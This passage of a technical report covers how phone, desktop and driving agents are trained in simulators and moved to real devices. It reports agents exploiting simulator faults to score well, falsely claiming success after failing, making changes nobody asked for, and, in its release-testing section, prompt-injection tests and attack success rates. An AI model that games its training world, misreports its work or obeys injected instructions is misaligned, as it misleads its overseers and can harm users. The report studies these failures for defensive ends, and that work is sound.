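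When a pop-up appears, the model may follow the advertisement and abandon its task, or keep pressing a button that the pop-up covers. When a function is several menus deep, the model tends to revisit the same few shallow pages instead of trying a new route.

The team blames both groups of failures on too little practice with real devices. That is plausible for the second group, but the classification doesn't prove it, because the team didn't compare two versions of Qwen 3.7 Plus that differed only in real-device practice. The first group is even less clearly a transfer problem, since agents make the same mistakes in simulation. Feng and colleagues tested 19 agents on 557 tasks in 17 imitation apps, and the best agent completed only 50.3%. Of the runs that used all 50 permitted steps, 83% contained the same action at least three times in a row. Some of those repeats may have been reasonable,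 but the imitation apps had no live advertisements or failing networks that could have caused them.

These percentages also don't measure a drop in performance. Qwen 3.7 Plus scored lower on MobileWorld, a simulated benchmark (62.3%), than on MobileWorld-Real. Because the two use different tasks, the scores don't show that real phones are easier, and the size of the gap remains unknown. As a rough upper estimate, real-world conditions would have caused 10% to 14% of attempts to fail if the 52.0% share from the failure classification held in both sets of real-phone tasks. The team added training on real phones for its own agent, which completed 92.2% of MobileWorld-Real.

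### What imitation apps leave out

Xiaomi's benchmark, RealMobile, has 100 tasks in 14 live apps, and 57 of the tasks involve more than one app. In one, the agent must compare a phone's price in two shops and put the cheaper offer in the cart. Human experts divided each task into milestones, usually three to six, and listed errors that reduce the score to zero, such as messaging the wrong person.

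UI-Venus-1.5-30B, an open model for operating phones, completed 77.6% of tasks on AndroidWorld, the emulator benchmark described earlier, but only 21.0% on RealMobile. RealMobile's harder tasks could explain much of the difference, but the model also completed only four of the benchmark's ten basic tasks, such as changing a playback setting, while Xiaomi's own agent completed all ten. This suggests that live apps are difficult in themselves, at least for a model unfamiliar with them. Xiaomi's agent had trained on many of the same apps, and ten tasks is a very small sample.

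Agents using live accounts also meet situations that an imitation includes only if its developers add them. One RealMobile task asks the agent to like a video, save it and tip its creator with the site's virtual coins. If the account has no coins left, the agent gets full marks for recognising this, but none if it buys more without permission. Cao and colleagues also list 14 situations in which their agent should stop or involve the user, including expired logins, CAPTCHAs, permission requests and payment checks. Such situations are hard to collect without real phones because many commercial apps detect emulators and won't run on them.

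AppSim-Bench shows that imitation apps can look convincing and still differ from real ones in these ways. Seven people compared screenshots of its imitation apps with the originals. They couldn't tell which was real in 46.3% of cases, and they mistook the imitation for the original in 19.0% of the rest. But Feng and colleagues acknowledge four simplifications in how the apps work.

| What they simplified | What an agent would miss in training |
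|---|---|
| Range of functions | Finding its way back from a page that works but has nothing to do with the task |
| Live content | Search results and recommendations that change between visits |
| Delays and loading failures | Deciding whether to wait, retry or give up |
| Amount of stored data | Finding one old order or message among years of others |

The first simplification is directly relevant to the exploration failures in Alibaba's classification. In AppSim-Bench, pages that no task needs show a "page under development" notice, from which an agent can tell that it has taken a wrong turn. Live apps don't show such notices. The notices seem to have little effect on the benchmark's scores, since only 28 of 654 checked runs reached one and still succeeded. But an agent trained there could come to depend on them.

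MobileGym has similar omissions. Its apps cover the main uses of each service, but they have no fraud checks, sudden delays or changes made by the company's servers unless a developer adds them.

### How both findings can be right

The retained gain and the failure shares measure different things. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks on a real phone and fails 65. Poor basic skills cause 50 of the failures, and pop-ups, awkward date pickers and other conditions missing from the simulator cause 15. In simulation, the same agent fails only the 50, and training there fixes 40 of them. The agent gains 40 percentage points in both settings, so its retained gain is 100%. However, it still fails 25 tasks on the real phone, and 15 of those failures, or 60%, come from conditions it never met in training.

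The four-billion-parameter model had so many basic weaknesses at first that ten steps of training in imitation apps could improve it a lot. Qwen 3.7 Plus had few of these weaknesses left, so a larger share of its failures would appear only in a live app. More training in the same imitation apps would probably help the first model much more than the second.

The choice of tasks widens the contrast. Wu and colleagues took theirs from a benchmark built around functions the imitation apps had, then removed the tasks they couldn't reproduce on the real phone. The Alibaba team started from people's everyday needs, whether or not an imitation of the app existed. Real-world obstacles were therefore probably rarer in the Redmi trial, where the trained model scored only 3.8 points lower than in simulation. To measure the gap for a strong agent, a team would have to run it several times on the same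 tasks in simulation and on a real phone, without using its simulated results to choose the tasks.

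## When an agent learns the faults of its training world

Training strengthens whatever works in the training world, including behaviour that works only because of a mistake in it. The mistake may be in the images, the predicted effects of actions, the scoring or what the world leaves out. Such behaviour is harder to notice than an ordinary weakness because the agent scores well in training.

### Distortions that give away the answer

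comma.ai had this problem with its redrawn video, where distortions grow as the car moves away from the human driver's path. The correct action in training is always to return to that path, so, as Goff and colleagues explain, a policy can steer by the distortions without learning to judge its position from the road.

A real camera doesn't produce these distortions, so a policy that depends on them will treat every real image as a sign that the car is on the right path. It will keep going straight even if wind has pushed the car half a metre to the left. Some of comma.ai's early policies behaved like this, recovering from errors in the simulator but not on the road.

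A policy may be relying on its training simulator's faults if it corrects its position there but not in a simulator that makes its images differently. The lane-centre test in MetaDrive checks for this, because MetaDrive draws every view directly from a 3D scene instead of shifting a recorded image. The policy trained in redrawn video passed all 24 of these tests, so it can't have been relying on the distortions alone. A more direct check would be to place a real car half a metre off-centre in its lane and see whether the policy plans a path back.

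comma.ai's remedy limits how much information passes from the policy's first network, which extracts features from the images, to its second, which chooses the action. The company adds random noise to the features so that together they carry only about 700 bits. Noise limits information because it makes similar values indistinguishable. If it typically shifts a feature by 0.2, the second network can't tell 0.50 from 0.51.

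The most information that one feature can carry is

C = ½ log₂(1 + S/N),

where S is the variance of the feature and N is the variance of the noise. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 500 independent features with equal shares of the 700 bits. Each carries 1.4 bits, so 1 + S/N = 2^2.8 ≈ 7, and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 6. At 1.4 bits, a feature can't reliably distinguish even three values, which would take about 1.6 bits.

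A limit of 700 bits would not prevent cheating by itself. The simulated car stays within about 4 metres of the recorded one, so its sideways displacement to the nearest 10 centimetres has only about 80 possible values, which take little more than 6 bits. The remedy also depends on comma.ai training the first network on labelled tasks such as finding road edges. The simulator's distortions don't help with these tasks, so training does little to make the network use its limited capacity to encode them. Practice in the simulator can't change this, because comma.ai trains only the second network there.

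The limit may also remove useful details, such as faint brake lights far ahead. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, improving the policy risked more cheating, which restricted the changes comma.ai could make.

### A small policy in a large simulator

In the same release notes, comma.ai says that a policy in a learned simulator "won't cheat" as long as it is smaller than the simulator. It connects this to the "big world hypothesis", the idea that an agent is always much smaller than the world it acts in. The reasoning seems to be that a small network can't learn all the peculiarities of a large one.

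Version 0.11 is consistent with this rule, since a small policy trained in a two-billion-parameter simulator works on real roads. But comma.ai's release notes report no test of the rule, such as training policies of different sizes in the same simulator, so the policy's success may have other causes.

The 2018 Doom experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber is evidence that an agent can exploit the faults of a learned model much larger than itself. The part of their agent that chose actions had about 1,000 parameters, while the model of the game had several million. When they set the model to be as predictable as possible, the agent scored about 2,090 in the model but 190 in the actual game, slightly worse than the 210 for random play. However, the agent could also read the model's internal memory, which made the model's faults easier to exploit, whereas comma.ai's policy receives only features from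 images.

A policy needs only one dependable cue to cheat in a simulator, and the distortions in redrawn video were simple enough for a small network to use. A large learned simulator may contain fewer such cues, but that would be because its images are better, not because the policy is small. Even without cheating, a policy of any size can learn a simulator's consistent errors, such as the slightly reduced sideways movement in comma.ai's generated video.

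### Actions that work only in the learned world

The Doom agent found actions whose effects the model predicted wrongly. Reinforcement learning tends to find such actions because it favors whatever scores best, and an action can score well just because the model predicts too good a result for it.

Suppose a robot can grasp a cup in 100 ways, each with a true success rate of 30%. A world model estimates the success rate of each, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the 100 estimates will average about 55%. Training will favour that grasp, and the robot's score in the model will rise by about 25 points even though it is no better at picking up cups.

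In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with robot arms. In one of their examples, the generated video shows a successful grasp, but the same actions fail when the robot carries them out. They blame both errors that build up from frame to frame and changes in the policy, which, as it improves, starts taking actions that were rare in the video model's training data. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) likewise reports that a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that only the changed policy reaches.

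Jiang and colleagues tested their method on 40 tasks in LIBERO, the simulated robot benchmark described earlier. They used LIBERO in place of the real world and trained the policy in generated video of it. The policy started with one demonstration per task. Each training method could then use 2,500 attempts in LIBERO for each group of ten tasks, either to train the policy directly or to train a world model.

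| Training after the demonstrations | All 40 tasks | Ten long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning in LIBERO itself | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| Reinforcement learning in an earlier learned simulator | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with the new method | 69.5% | 35.8% |

Practice in the earlier simulator raised the average score but did not improve results on the long tasks, where prediction errors have the most time to build up. That fits the explanation, but the scores don't measure how often a policy exploited an error. The two learned simulators also use different video generators, so better video may explain part of the new method's advantage. That advantage was smaller when the policy started with the full set of demonstrations, with the new method scoring 96.0% and the earlier simulator 92.4%.

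The new method shortens the model's predictions that the policy depends on by starting some practice runs close to a decisive moment, such as just before a grasp that the current policy tends to miss. Longer runs are less accurate. The LPIPS difference between generated and true frames was 0.047 for runs of 128 frames and 0.091 for runs of 512.

Jiang and colleagues also update the world model during training. They train it on 1,500 attempts by the original policy, improve the policy inside it, then collect 1,000 attempts by the improved policy and train the model again. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), another method for training robots in generated video, also feeds each new policy's attempts back into the model. It emphasizes near misses, where the robot fails because of a small error in its movement.

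Another remedy penalises uncertainty. Engineers can train several world models on the same data and measure how much their predictions disagree. If r is the predicted reward and u is the disagreement, the policy trains on

r − λu,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. This discourages actions that the models know little about, but it can't catch a mistake that all of them make. Adding randomness to a single model can also help, because the policy can no longer count on one particular error. With more randomness, the best Doom agent scored about 920 in the model and 1,090 in the actual game.

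This fault shows up as a success rate that rises in the learned world but not when engineers replay the same actions in the real environment. The false successes in TextWorld, described earlier, show how large the difference between the two rates can be.

### Scores that are wrong

Even when a world responds correctly, it can score the agent incorrectly. In Echoverse's lodging marketplace, the control for the number of guests silently failed, so a correct booking never registered and the agent appeared to be at fault. After Pandya and colleagues repaired the control, the share of affected booking tasks that could be completed rose from 48% to 78%. In the chat application, the verifier no longer matched the data and could grade only 34% of tasks. Realigning the two raised this to 99%.

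An impossible task produces no successful runs, so a training set made only of successes leaves it out, and the agent gets less practice with the broken feature, in this case setting the number of guests. Pandya and colleagues report that their model's score on the marketplace rose from 16.2% to 38.5% over two rounds of repair and retraining. Some of that increase may come from repairs to the test rather than a better agent.

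When no agent can solve a group of tasks, the training environment may be at fault. In Echoverse's forum, agents failed every task in one set of 37. After the team fixed the interface and made the pages load faster, agents solved 36 of them. The team labels each failure by whether it comes from the database, the application's code, the interface, the task's wording or the verifier. It then tests each repair in the running application and reverses any that make things worse. It uses the remaining failures to decide what the agent should practise next.

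Scores can also be too high, especially when an AI model judges success from screenshots. *GUI-GENESIS* compared such a judge with a code-based check on the same 149 generated apps.

| Agent's training | Success according to the AI judge | Success according to the code |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.8% | 38.9% |
| Real mini-apps, AI judge | 63.8% | 44.3% |
| Generated apps, AI judge | 69.8% | 47.7% |
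| Generated apps, reward in code | 71.8% | 49.0% |

The judge's scores were 19 to 25 points higher than the code's. In one case, the code detected that the agent had booked a ride with the wrong intermediate stops, but the judge did not. Training on real mini-apps added eight successes by the code's count but did not change the judge's score.

The code may also be wrong, because about 17% of all the generated apps failed their automatic tests. If the same share of these 149 apps was broken and rejected every attempt, that could explain up to 17 points of the difference. The judge probably overrates success, but perhaps by less than the full difference in the table.

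Wu and colleagues had people check an AI judge's verdicts on all 118 real-phone runs in the MobileGym trial. The judge got 12 wrong (10.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 17%). A second judge, GPT-5.4, also made 12 errors, some of them on different runs. Comparing two judges would therefore reveal some mistakes, but people would still have to look for those both judges made.

A generous judge doesn't always train a worse agent, because many reinforcement-learning methods compare several attempts at the same task, and adding the same bonus to every attempt doesn't change the comparison. The danger comes from errors that the agent can influence, for example if the judge tends to give higher scores to attempts that end with a confident message. Evidence of actual harm is weak, since results with the two kinds of reward in *GUI-GENESIS* differed by one task.

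A check can correctly verify the requested result and still miss damage elsewhere. The nine agents that Wu and colleagues tested made a change that the task didn't call for in 4.7% to 14.5% of runs. MobileGym reduces the reward for runs that make such changes, which gives the agent a reason to avoid them.

### Obstacles that never appear

A training world can also teach bad habits through what it leaves out. *AutoGUIWorld* gives statistics for 4,153 generated desktop trajectories, none of which contains a recorded obstacle such as a login page or a permission prompt. No Ubuntu trajectories fail, and only 0.29% of those on Windows and 0.68% on macOS do, about eight in total. These figures don't cover the Chrome trajectories, but the instructions for generating web pages rule out cookie banners and newsletter pop-ups, which are common on real sites.

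The likely effects on an agent are inferred from this data, not measured. An agent that copied the desktop endings exactly would report failure in only about 0.2% of tasks, even if many more of its real tasks were impossible. The pipeline can generate impossible tasks, which the planner must either refuse at once or report as failed after checking the relevant menu. The statistics may leave out immediate refusals, because they count only endings with a generated screenshot. But if an ordinary task needs something that isn't on the screen, the planner has to choose the closest achievable interpretation. An agent trained on such examples could learn to archive a message when it can't find the delete button, instead of telling the user it is stuck.

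The agent also cannot learn to ask for help, because none of its 14 actions sends a question to the user. When it is unsure, it can only continue or end the task. The planner is instructed to treat a question such as "How do I…?" as a request to carry out the operation. Someone who asks how to close an account may only want to know the steps, but an agent that has learned this habit might close it.

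The scripts lack examples of recovery because nearly every action in them works. The quality filter removes steps in which a click has no visible effect, since these are usually drawing errors. On a real computer, a click may do nothing because the page is still loading or a required field is empty. The agent gets little practice in noticing this and waiting or trying something else. This could contribute to repeated tapping like that seen in phone tests, although the agents in those tests had different training data. The trained agent's slightly lower macOSWorld safety score is too uncertain to count as evidence.

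Signs of these gaps include an agent repeating the same action until it runs out of steps, or declaring success after failing. Wu and colleagues found false claims of success in 15.9% to 39.6% of runs, depending on the agent. The strongest agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made them in 34.0% of runs and failed in 41.2%, so more than four-fifths of its failures ended with a claim of success. A better agent may therefore need closer checking when it reports that it has finished.

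Reinforcement learning can provide some of the missing practice if the world contains obstacles and the reward penalises false claims. MobileGym's reward penalises them, and its trained model later got past the disabled "Post" button on Reddit. Pandya and colleagues also say reinforcement learning taught their agent when to stop and recover. But their evidence is a higher overall success rate, which doesn't show how often the agent recovered from a mistake.

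For imitation learning, engineers can add demonstrations of what to do when a save fails, a login expires or a pop-up covers the next button. They can also add an action for asking the user and include more tasks that should end in a refusal, though too many refusals could teach the agent to give up on tasks it can do. Obviously impossible tasks could also teach it a new shortcut. The examples in *AutoGUIWorld*'s instructions include setting the default Python version to Python 4 and switching Chrome's language to Xenothian, neither of which exists. An agent could learn to refuse whenever it sees an unfamiliar name, without checking the menu. Pairing each impossible task with a nearly identical possible one would make that shortcut less useful, because the agent would have to check the available options to tell them apart.

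## Adapting a trained policy to real devices and vehicles

Even after a team fixes the known faults in its simulator, a real phone or car will differ from it. The team can vary the simulator before training, measure the real device and correct for the differences, guide the policy while it runs, or continue training on real experience, but no single method removes every difference. The methods are listed roughly in order of the resources they require, from least to most, though a team using an agent that someone else has already trained would start with guidance.

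### Varying the simulator

Domain randomization varies a simulator's settings during training. If ξ stands for settings such as font size or steering delay, and engineers draw them from a range p, training maximises

E_{ξ∼p}[J(π, ξ)],

where J(π, ξ) is the policy's average score under those settings. A policy with a memory doesn't have to find one compromise for all of them. If the last two seconds of video show the car turning late, the policy can infer a long steering delay and allow for it.

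| Part of the gap | What to vary on a screen | What to vary in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Theme, fonts, window size, position of buttons | Light, weather, camera height and angle |
| Dynamics | Loading times, failed requests, pop-ups | Steering delay, wind, slope of the road |
| Task mix | Names, amount of stored data, wording of requests | Road types, density of traffic |

Engineers have to keep the training labels correct when they change a scene. If a new layout moves the "Save" button, the recorded click has to move with it. The range of variation also matters, because an agent that often encounters ten-second loading times may learn to wait before every action.

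Varying the appearance helped in the phone experiments by Ning and colleagues, but it covers only the differences engineers think of. An agent trained in Echoverse was still much weaker on new types of calendar than on familiar ones. Loading times are an obvious thing to vary more, since practice apps often respond at once.

### Steering delay, wind and camera angle

comma.ai varies the car's behaviour through its separate vehicle model. If the policy asks for a gentle right turn, the vehicle model can apply the turn late and add a gust from the right. This noise prepares the policy for different cars and also creates the small errors from which it learns to recover.

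Differences between the simulator and a real car can be large enough to affect steering. At 25 metres per second, a car travels 5 metres during an extra delay of 0.2 seconds. A policy trained with a shorter delay may steer harder when the car doesn't respond in time, overshoot and start weaving. A 2-degree sideways slope accelerates a car downhill at about 0.34 metres per second squared, which would move it nearly 70 centimetres in two seconds if nothing opposed it.

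comma.ai's early experiments show both the value and the limits of this noise. In 2021, the company tested a copied policy in redrawn video. It strayed from the human's path even without disturbances, and lag and wind made it far worse. Training with these disturbances dealt with dynamics but not with appearance, so a policy could still cheat by using the distortions in the images.

Engineers can also measure a difference and correct for it. *openpilot 0.9.9* introduced a program that estimates the delay between a steering command and the car's response, which varies even between cars of the same model. At first the program ran in shadow mode, so its estimates did not affect the steering. After checking the data, comma.ai switched it on in *openpilot 0.10*. The company expected more accurate steering on some cars but did not report a measured improvement.

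The camera's position and angle also matter. If a camera points one degree to the side, a car 50 metres ahead appears almost 90 centimetres from its true position. Software can correct for a known angle, but a camera in a new place may see different things. comma.ai's newest device has its driver-facing camera in a different position, so the company is adding recordings from that device to the training data for its driver-monitoring model, according to *openpilot 0.10.3*. That model checks the driver's attention and doesn't steer.

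### Giving a screen agent instructions

A computer-use agent may fail because it doesn't know the software. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a tutorial could supply the missing knowledge without further training. They paired each of 360 OSWorld tasks and 169 ScienceBoard tasks with a written tutorial. At each step, the agent proposed three actions, and the same model, prompted as a judge, chose one.

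The team also gave the judge a preview of each candidate action's result. In one version, a language model described the probable result. In another, the team saved the state of a virtual machine, carried out each action, recorded the screens that followed and restored the machine. These screens were at least as accurate as any that a learned simulator could predict.

| Help given to Qwen3-VL-32B | OSWorld tasks, 50 steps | ScienceBoard tasks |
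|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 14.8% |
| Judge | 47.4% | 18.3% |
| Tutorial | 51.7% | 36.1% |
| Tutorial and judge | 57.4% | 40.2% |
| Tutorial, judge and predicted descriptions, three steps ahead | 52.3% | 33.7% |
| Tutorial, judge and true screens, three steps ahead | 58.0% | 42.4% |

On OSWorld, adding the true screens to a tutorial and a judge raised the score by only 0.6 points, or about two tasks in 360. The scores of three repeated runs differed by more than that. The predicted descriptions lowered the score, and Nguyen and colleagues found invented details in them.

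The tutorials helped most with scientific software, which the model's training had probably covered least. A stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, gained less on OSWorld, where a tutorial and a judge raised its score from 65.7% to 71.0%.

People had followed 110 of the OSWorld tutorials to confirm that they worked. Google's Gemini wrote the rest after searching the web and looking at each task's opening screen, so its tutorials could name the exact files and menus involved and came close to worked solutions. On the 110 tasks where the team tried both kinds, the more general human-checked tutorials did about as well (74.5% and 75.0%), which suggests that the extra detail didn't make the test too easy. The judge alone had reached 69.6% on those tasks, so tutorials helped less there than across the full set.

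Looking ahead worked better in the tests in *Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used a simulator of Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The simulator first describes in writing the change an action would cause, then draws the resulting screen. In one example, an agent that has to protect an Excel workbook with a password compares the predicted results of several clicks and chooses "Protect Workbook".

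The predicted pictures raised the task scores of all four agents the team tested by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B gained the most, rising from 39.0% to 41.9%, while GPT-4o rose from 45.6% to 47.2%. Showing the agents the written description along with the pictures lowered all four scores, and two agents then did worse than with no prediction. Guan and colleagues suspect that the text and picture sometimes contradicted each other.

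The two studies are compatible, because the agents in *Computer-Using World Model* had no tutorials. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the tutorials, showing the agent the true screens two steps ahead raised its OSWorld score from 47.4% to 50.6%, a gain similar to the one in *Computer-Using World Model*. An agent with a tutorial can already learn from it what a button does, so a picture of the result adds little.

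More accurate pictures of future screens also don't help a judge that misreads them. Nguyen and colleagues had Gemini classify 2,116 runs that failed even with true future screens. The most common problem was misjudging whether the task was complete, followed by failing to recognise progress. They tested only Qwen models, none of which had been trained specifically to reason about future screens, so a better judge might make better use of the same screens.

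For documented software, a team should try a tutorial and a judge before building a simulator to predict the results of actions. Prediction may be more useful for undocumented software or before an irreversible action, though neither study measured its effect on serious mistakes. Tutorials mainly fill gaps in the agent's knowledge and don't fix problems such as slow-loading pages. They also expose the agent to outside text, which creates another opening for prompt injection.

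### From synthetic practice to real practice

If the agent still fails, the team can continue training it on real experience. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, tested how much synthetic practice reduces the need for real data. Their system, DreamGym, uses a language model to simulate a website. The model reads the agent's action, reasons about its effect, and writes the next page as a short list of buttons and text. DreamGym also creates harder versions of tasks that the agent passes only some of the time.

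They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for WebShop, an imitation online shop. Here, "real" means the original WebShop environment.

| Reinforcement learning | Real interactions | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| Original environment only | 80,000 | 65.0% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.9% |
| DreamGym, then the original environment | 5,000 | 75.0% |

With about ten interactions per attempt, the combined method needed roughly 500 real attempts instead of 8,000. Across three models, three environments and two training methods, it beat training only in the original environment in 15 of 18 comparisons. In the other three, the scores differed by at most 1.2 points. On WebArena, however, the extra real training added little to DreamGym alone in most cases, and every score was below 15%.

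The count of 5,000 also doesn't include the recordings used to train DreamGym to simulate the websites. Teams can often reuse existing recordings, but a company with new software would have to collect its own. Because both stages presented pages as text, the experiment didn't test whether an agent can adjust to unfamiliar images.

### Qwen-UI-Agent's hundred phones

The Alibaba team used a more expensive method for its own agent, Qwen-UI-Agent. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes a fleet of over 100 physical phones with more than 150 apps, which the team used to collect examples and run reinforcement learning. A scheduler sends each task to a phone with a working connection and a valid login. Each phone can run several apps on separate virtual screens, which let the fleet make about twenty times as many attempts. The team still relied on simulation for scale, running up to 10,000 simulated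 environments at once.

Failed attempts also provide training examples. An AI judge picks out the steps that made progress, the moment when the agent began to reconsider, and any stretch where it recovered from a mistake. Flawless demonstrations don't include such recoveries. The team found that training on the selected pieces worked at least as well as training on complete runs that a program had marked as successful.

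A further stage targets recurring errors, including the repeated taps found in the team's earlier failure analysis. Each action earns the reward

r = F(w₁C + w₂CQ − λ₁S − λ₂L).

F is 1 if the action has a valid format and 0 otherwise. C measures whether the agent chose the right type of action, and Q measures details such as where it clicked. S penalises a wrong action in a sensitive situation, and L penalises repetition. The weights w and λ set the importance of each term.

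The agent has an action for asking the user about risky steps. It can request missing information or get confirmation before a payment, and a person can take over for a CAPTCHA. The agent then continues from the phone's new state.

The 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen-UI-Agent completed 92.2% of tasks in MobileWorld-Real and 97.5% in AndroidDaily, both on real phones, and 82.1% in the simulated MobileWorld benchmark. These results don't show how much training on real phones helped. Qwen-UI-Agent failed 7.8% of tasks in MobileWorld-Real and 17.9% in MobileWorld, while the best competing model, Seed 2.1 Pro, failed 11.3% and 26.8%. Qwen-UI-Agent therefore had about a third fewer failures on both benchmarks. If training on real phones had mainly taught it to handle live conditions, its advantage should have been larger on real devices. However, the team also trained it in an adapted version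 of MobileWorld's environment, which may have raised its simulated score. Comparing the same model trained with and without real phones would be a clearer test.

### How much driving a new country or vehicle takes

Wayve, a London driving-software company, has released some of the few figures on adapting a driving policy. UKTN's *Wayve's AI driving model successfully adapts to US behaviours* (2025) reports that a policy developed in the UK performed about as well in the US after the company collected 500 hours of American driving. That took eight weeks, according to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*. Performance improved fivefold after the first 100 hours, and the magazine reports a 40-fold improvement after another 400. On a new type of vehicle, performance improved eightfold after 100 hours of driving.

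EV Magazine doesn't report what Wayve measured, so these multiples are hard to interpret. An eightfold improvement from a very poor start could still leave a policy worse than it was in its original vehicle. Wayve's policy had also learned from real driving in the UK, so the figures may underestimate what a policy trained only in simulation would need. FDM-1 needed less than an hour of driving data, but its task was only to steer around one block.

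Varied training data seems to reduce the need for local driving data. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that training on British, American and German data together improved results in all three countries more than training on local data alone. In June 2025, Wayve (2025) said it had driven one model in 90 cities without retraining it. By February 2026 the total had passed 500, according to a company announcement carried by its investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. The truck company Waabi says its software moved from a Peterbilt truck to a Volvo without new data. But the number of cities reveals little about how well the model drove in each, and none of these companies' claims replaces a test on the new roads.

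### What adaptation can erase

Further training changes the same network weights that store earlier skills. If training minimises only the error on new examples, L_new, nothing protects an old skill that those examples don't use. Engineers can add old examples and minimise

L_new + λL_old,

where λ sets the importance of the old ones. Researchers call this rehearsal. The Alibaba team mixed in correct answers to general questions that the starting model could already solve. These preserved its abilities better than hard questions it had failed, which pulled the training towards new skills. After phone training, the model was about as good at general reasoning as before, whereas game training had lowered SIMA 2's scores in mathematics and science.

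Safe habits are especially easy to lose because they appear in few examples. Staff often clear permission prompts and renew logins before a trial, so the agent gets little practice stopping for them. A reward for finishing tasks may also teach it that asking permission wastes a step. The Alibaba team found that its models sometimes clicked when they should have used a rarer action, such as asking the user, so it collected more examples of those situations.

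Teams should repeat the same tests after every change, including a new camera, app version or source of tutorials. For a screen agent, the tests should cover its original practice tasks, a fixed set of tasks on real devices, and situations where it should refuse, ask or stop. For a driving policy, they should cover recovery from small steering errors, lane changes and approaches to stopped vehicles, with different delays and lighting. They should also include the cities and vehicles that the policy handled before. Changing one thing at a time makes a new failure easier to trace.

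An update can raise an agent's average score while breaking tasks it used to pass. Suppose an agent passes 180 of 200 tasks before an update and 184 after it. The update might have fixed 16 tasks and broken 12, including every task that required permission, so the team needs to examine those 12 separately. Small safety tests can also miss a decline in safe behavior. If an agent asks before paying in all of 50 trials, it could still fail to ask in up to about 6% of cases, at 95% confidence.

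The Alibaba team builds some of this repetition into training. It keeps testing the agent on mastered tasks and returns a task to full practice if performance on it falls.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

Several faults can produce the same symptom, so the causes below are starting points for an investigation.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misses buttons in the real app | Layout or size differs from practice | Vary layout, fonts and screen size, and check the click labels |
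| It taps repeatedly while a page loads | The practice app always responded at once | Add random delays and failed requests |
| It searches the wrong menus in unfamiliar software | It lacks knowledge of the software | Provide a tutorial, then add a judge |
| It reports success after failing | The reward accepted false claims | Correct the verifier and penalise false claims |
| It stops asking before payments after an update | Adaptation weakened a safe habit | Restore the old version and rehearse examples that require asking |
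| The car weaves within its lane | Steering delay differs from training | Measure the delay, then widen the range in simulation |
| The car recovers in simulation but stays off-centre on the road | The policy relies on image faults | Limit the image information it receives and test it in a different simulator |
| Driving worsens after a camera moves | The policy has not trained on the new view | Correct the camera angle, then add recordings from the new position |
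| The car struggles with junctions in a new country | Training lacked the local rules and road layouts | Add local driving while rehearsing the old roads |

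## Safety tests before a computer-use agent is released

An agent can score well on a benchmark and still be unsafe to release. If a user asks it to pay an electricity bill that arrived by email, for example, a success score records only whether the agent paid it. A release test has to cover five further questions, and an agent can do well on one of them and badly on another.

| Question | A version of the bill task that tests it |
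|---|---|
| Does the agent refuse harmful requests? | The user asks it to send fake bills to the neighbours |
| Does it resist prompt injection? | The email contains instructions to pay someone else |
| Does it avoid damage nobody asked for? | The bill is ordinary, and the tester checks what else changed |
| Does it ask before consequential steps? | The bill is ten times the usual amount |
| Does it report truthfully what it did? | The bank's page fails before the payment goes through |

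Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, which also describe a new model's safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model released in September 2026 that can operate browsers and desktops. The card mostly compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Refusing harmful requests

A refusal test has to check the agent's actions as well as its final message, since an agent could say it won't help with a fraud after it has submitted the form. OpenAI builds its test from difficult conversations with real users, and reports that Astra was better than Sol at recognising harmful requests and not acting on them. It also measures how often its models refuse legitimate requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

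A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may not refuse them when it operates a screen. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more vulnerable to harmful misuse when they worked through a graphical interface, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. In some tests, they knowingly gave small amounts of help with serious crimes. This may be because models learn to refuse mainly from conversations, while a harmful task on a screen consists of ordinary-looking clicks. If so, refusal learned in conversations does not fully transfer to screens, and developers need to test it there.

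OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark, tests the safety of computer-use agents with 150 tasks on the OSWorld desktop. The tasks cover deliberate misuse, prompt injection and the agent's own mistakes. The benchmark's original scores are for models that developers have since replaced several times, so it is now more useful as a test design than as a guide to how safe current agents are.

### Resisting prompt injection

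To test for prompt injection, a tester gives the agent a legitimate task and puts hostile instructions in something it will read during the task, such as a web page or an email. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's goal, for example by disclosing private data or moving money.

In OpenAI's internal test, an automated attacker writes the instructions. Astra resisted them 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for the previous model, so failures became about 18 times rarer. But OpenAI also used this kind of attacker to train Astra, and an agent may resist familiar attacks better than new ones.

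Attacks from outside the company are a harder test. Gray Swan, which specialises in attacking AI systems, tested Astra with 1,810 selected attacks on coding, tool use and computer use. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers would succeed against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for Sol. The figure combines all three kinds of work, so the rate for computer use alone could be higher or lower.

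The number of attempts matters because a hostile page can attack every agent that visits it. Even at a failure rate of 0.21%, if 10,000 agents visited the page, it would take over about 21 of them.

The same average over several attempts can also come from very different patterns of vulnerability. If all of Gray Swan's scenarios were equally vulnerable and each attempt were independent, a rate of 8.5% after 15 attempts would mean that each attack attempt succeeds about 0.6% of the time. But the rate could also be 8.5% if attacks nearly always succeeded in one scenario in twelve and never in the rest. A developer could look for the cause in those few scenarios and fix it, whereas a small weakness in every scenario is harder to remove.

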